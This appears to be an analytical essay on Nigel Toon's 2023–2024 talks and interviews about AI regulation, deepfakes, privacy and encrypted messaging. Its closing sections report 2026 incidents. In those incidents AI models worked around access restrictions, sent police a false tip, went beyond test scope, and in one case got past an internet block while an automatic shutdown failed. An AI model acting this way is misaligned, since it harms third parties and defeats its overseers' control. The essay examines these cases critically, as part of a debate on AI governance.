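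Toon spoke to another financial audience on 14 May, when Goldman Sachs (2024) recorded his conversation with Clif Marriott of its Global Banking & Markets division. They discussed how better semiconductors would power "an AI-enabled future".

The Harrogate talk was for the general public. Harrogate International Festivals' *Timeless Minds* (2024) advertised it as part of a "cabaret-style evening" at the Crown Hotel, with tickets at £18. The festival's page for the recording opens with an unattributed quotation, "Those who understand how AI thinks are about to win big". The book's introduction ends with the grander claim that such people will be "inheriting the Earth". Both lines help sell the book, and in both the winners are people who understand AI, which fits Toon's idea of AI as a tool better than it fits talk of machines that replace their makers.

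### The Bristol and Charleston panels

At two events Toon shared the stage with people well placed to disagree with him. Headfirst Bristol's *AI* lists the first, "AI - It's the End of the World as we know it", at the Hen & Chicken in Bristol on 24 April. The other speakers were Heather Child, who writes speculative fiction, and Colin Gavaghan, Professor of Digital Futures at Bristol University, with Rudy Millard as host. The University of Bristol's listing, *AI*, gives the topics as health, climate change, crime, jobs, privacy, the effect on democracy, and whether society will strike the right balance between innovation and "protective regulation". It doesn't mention AGI, despite the event's title.

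The Charleston panel in May put Toon beside Verity Harding, director of the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge's Bennett Institute and a former head of policy at DeepMind. Madhumita Murgia, the *Financial Times*'s artificial intelligence editor, was to question them. Charleston billed the event, *AI*, as a discussion of "risks and rewards". Murgia had just published *Code Dependent*, about people already affected by AI, including low-paid workers who label training data and women whose faces had appeared in deepfake pornography. She could have asked Toon about such harms, which have nothing to do with runaway machines and which better public understanding of neural networks would do little to prevent. But both organisers wrote their listings in advance, and there is no record of what she asked him or whether anyone on either panel challenged him.

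## Two interviews on who should control AI

Toon discussed who should make the rules for AI in two interviews. In October 2023, before his book came out, he appeared on a podcast from the technology news site UKTN, just ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In September 2024, the Dorset magazine Marshwood Vale published a two-page interview with him by Fergus Byrne.

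The magazine gives more of Toon's thinking, but in *Who Knows What You Are Thinking* Byrne mixes quotes and paraphrases of Toon with his own opinions. The most alarming line, that "we are already controlled by a foreign power", is Byrne's own description of overseas technology companies. The view that neither companies nor governments sound like a good choice to read people's messages is also Byrne's.

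### Deepfakes and personal data

Byrne paraphrases Toon as saying that deepfakes, such as a video of someone speaking with the message changed, should obviously be illegal. According to the article, people were "currently allowed" to do such things, which was only partly right. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent had been an offence since January 2024, although making one was still legal.

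Parliament has since gone further. An Act of 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of someone without consent, according to Bailie's briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026). Only magistrates can try these cases, which keeps sentences short. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Prosecution is still difficult, which IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) attributes to anonymity, the need for data from platforms, and international borders. Its examples include images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company.

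These laws cover intimate images, so Toon's example of an altered speech mostly falls outside them. Such a video might be fraud or defamation, depending on its purpose. A total ban on deepfakes would also cover satire, and films in which a studio alters an actor's lips to match a dubbed voice. A workable law would probably have to depend on consent or on an intention to deceive, and Byrne's article doesn't record which deepfakes Toon would allow.

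Toon also proposed a framework for governments to assess AI and make it safer, though the article describes little of it. He thought users should know what they are giving away. He wanted clearer information about cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, and plainer warnings from social media companies, search engines and shops about what they might do with customers' data. The framework would protect the privacy of businesses as well as individuals.

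Clearer warnings would probably help only a little. British websites already have to ask before setting most cookies, and many people click whatever makes the box go away. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading the policy of every site they visited would take an American more than 200 hours a year. Warnings also do little about inference. A shopper may willingly share a list of her purchases without guessing that a model can infer from it that she is pregnant. Limits on what companies may do with data would protect people who never read the warning.

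### China and "Christian values"

Toon told Byrne that countries regulate technology differently largely because their values differ. He said that people in the West grew up in an "Abrahamic environment" with "Christian values", and believe that everybody is equal and should think independently. People in China, he said, grew up under a more authoritarian system based on Confucius and "rely on the leaders to keep them safe". He also saw that this system can be dangerous for anyone who speaks against the state. Byrne worried that someone could fake the evidence.

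The main objection is that countries with the same cultural inheritance have had very different governments. South Korea and Taiwan both have deep Confucian traditions, and both were authoritarian until the late 1980s and are now democracies. That change happened much too quickly to be explained by a philosophy some 2,500 years old. Spain and Portugal were Christian countries under dictators until the 1970s. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, and voters can't remove it, so its leaders never have to show that the public shares their idea of safety. Toon comes close to this point himself when he presents the safety argument as something "the Chinese leaders would say".

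Deepfake laws don't divide along cultural lines either. According to Bailie, South Korea has one of the strictest, with up to seven years in prison for making a sexual deepfake and up to three for watching one. Bailie finds that legislators tend to fit new offences into their country's existing criminal law. Since January 2023, China has required services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the consent of the person shown, which is closer to what Toon asked for than English law is.

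In Guernsey, Toon had compared China with the United States. Bailiwick Express paraphrases him as saying that Chinese officials understand AI well and that China, unlike the US, already uses it to remove pornography from social media automatically. But Facebook and YouTube have banned pornography for years and use software to find it. The difference is that the state sets the rules in China, while American companies mostly choose their own. Musk's X, for example, chose to allow pornography. Democracies also restrict content by law. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out new criminal offences relating to pornography in England and Wales.

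### Who should read private messages

Toon's hardest question to Byrne was about messaging apps. He wanted regulation to stop them from spreading false information. To find harmful messages, an app's owner would "need to look at all of your messages", which would break customers' trust. The owner would also have to decide which were harmful, but people disagree about what is bad, and laws differ between countries. Toon then asked whether Musk should make that decision, or "you and your representatives in government". Musk was a topical example because he had spent August 2024 attacking the British government over its response to riots.

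Toon seems to favour the representatives, but no third party has to read the messages. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption: the sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company passes on text it can't read, and a minister who demanded a copy would get the same scrambled text.

An app could get round this by checking messages on the phone before encrypting them. The simplest method is hash matching, which turns each picture into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. This suits pictures of child abuse that police have already identified, because nobody has to interpret them again. False information is much harder to detect, because a program would have to judge new text in context. WhatsApp carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000,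 it would make about 10 million mistakes a day. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Software and a huge team of moderators would do most of the judging, whoever was officially in charge.

A messaging service can also limit harm without reading everything. Recipients can already see a message and can report it, which sends WhatsApp the last five messages from that sender. Reporting works well against threats and fraud, but it fails when offenders trade abuse images, because both sides want the message, or when the recipient believes a lie. Slowing the spread of lies may help. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from passing a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, which it could do without knowing the contents of any message. It reported that such forwarding fell by 70%.

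Courts can deal with individual messages after they are sent. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it is an offence to send a message, public or private, that you know to be false, if you intend it to cause real harm and have no reasonable excuse. Parliament wrote that rule and magistrates apply it. Police can often get the evidence from the sender's or recipient's phone without anyone scanning everyone else's. Toon is right that elected representatives have the better claim to write the rules, but it doesn't follow that they or Musk should have access to the messages.

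The same Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to look for child abuse material, even in private messages. Ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom could do this only where technically feasible, and the power's effect on encrypted apps is still unsettled. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that in November Ofcom proposed stricter duties to tackle such material, including AI-generated images, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Neither the power nor the proposal is aimed at false information, which was Toon's concern.

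### Big Tech and the government

Toon had sounded less willing to rely on government a year earlier. According to the notes for UKTN's *Getting AI safety right*, he explained the danger of letting Big Tech shape regulation and why he believed the government wasn't equipped to rein in AI's risks. He gave his reasoning that month in an essay, *AI Safety Summit* (Toon, 2023), where he told readers to be "very wary" of technology leaders who ask for regulation. He argued that governments lacked the skills to write good rules, so they might ask those same leaders for help and end up with rules that kept new competitors out.

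Toon was running one of those competitors. On the podcast he called Graphcore the "seller of the picks and shovels" of the AI boom and said that Nvidia had "almost a monopoly position". The host, Jane Wakefield, asked about his plan to seek new investment after Graphcore's losses widened and it lost a deal to supply Microsoft. That was a fair question for someone warning about commercial interests, but his answer isn't in the notes.

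The warning is still reasonable, and researchers who don't sell chips have made similar ones. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, from September 2026, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies". Fazl Barez of Oxford worried about companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". The same month, OpenAI promised to advance industry-led standards "with or without government support".

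Toon proposed independent international institutions to help set standards, much as bodies in medicine and aviation maintain standards and investigate accidents. He wanted governments and the technology industry to sponsor them jointly. Industry money could easily give companies back the influence he was trying to remove, unless they had to pay and had no say in how the institutions spent it. He also wanted developers to adopt the doctors' principle of "first do no harm", with awards to encourage them. But most software developers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence that a regulator can take away.

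By May 2024 he was assuring his Guernsey audience, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the UK's AI unit was already considering privacy, deepfakes and persuasion, particularly where rogue states were involved. He probably meant the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which the government had created from its Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023. Its creation could explain his change of tone. An article in PoliticsHome had argued in autumn 2023 that governments had until then lacked the skills to understand AI systems, and that the taskforce, with £100m of public money, was a big step towards gaining them.

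Even so, he offered the audience very little. Considering a problem is far from solving it, and the institute tests models but cannot make rules or block a release. Guernsey also makes its own laws. The institute's skills have not prevented mistakes either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and a model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

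Toon's remark to Byrne about elected representatives fits with his doubts about government if he meant that representatives have the right to decide, whatever their expertise. Parliament can decide how much privacy people should have and take advice on what is technically possible.

### Governance and human control

These arguments are about governance, meaning who makes and enforces the rules for AI, rather than whether people can control the systems themselves. A company could have full control of a model and use it to spy on its customers, and a parliament could pass a good law that no engineer knows how to make a model obey. Toon's essay connects the two issues by arguing that regulation should control the developers and "cannot rely on the AI controlling itself", which works only if the developers can control the AI.

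Toon generally assumed that humans could control AI. The essay calls AI a "powerful tool", and Byrne paraphrases him as saying that humans still run it. Two episodes in autumn 2026 make this harder to take for granted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one case, from 18 July, in which a model sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

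OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to a research model that got past its internet block and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

Toon could reply that people detected these problems and stopped them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, somebody acknowledged it three minutes later, and a person eventually ended the run. The company decided not to resume training that model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then called for structured safety documentation before any such training continues, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment and monitoring from research through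 to release. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. On that account, engineers are finding and fixing faults in a powerful machine, much as Toon would expect.

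The details are less reassuring, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip only when Anthropic told them, nearly 12 weeks after the model sent it. Nobody knows how many other cases the monitors missed, so the ones they caught aren't enough to judge how good they are. The comparison with ordinary tools is also strained, since a faulty tool can be dangerous but doesn't look for ways to escape. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

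Toon anticipated some of this in his 2023 essay. He wrote that the fear of falling behind could make companies and countries rush ahead, with "negative issues only coming to light later", and he wanted strong independent institutes to protect the public. In September 2026, OpenAI itself decided when to stop training and when to resume.
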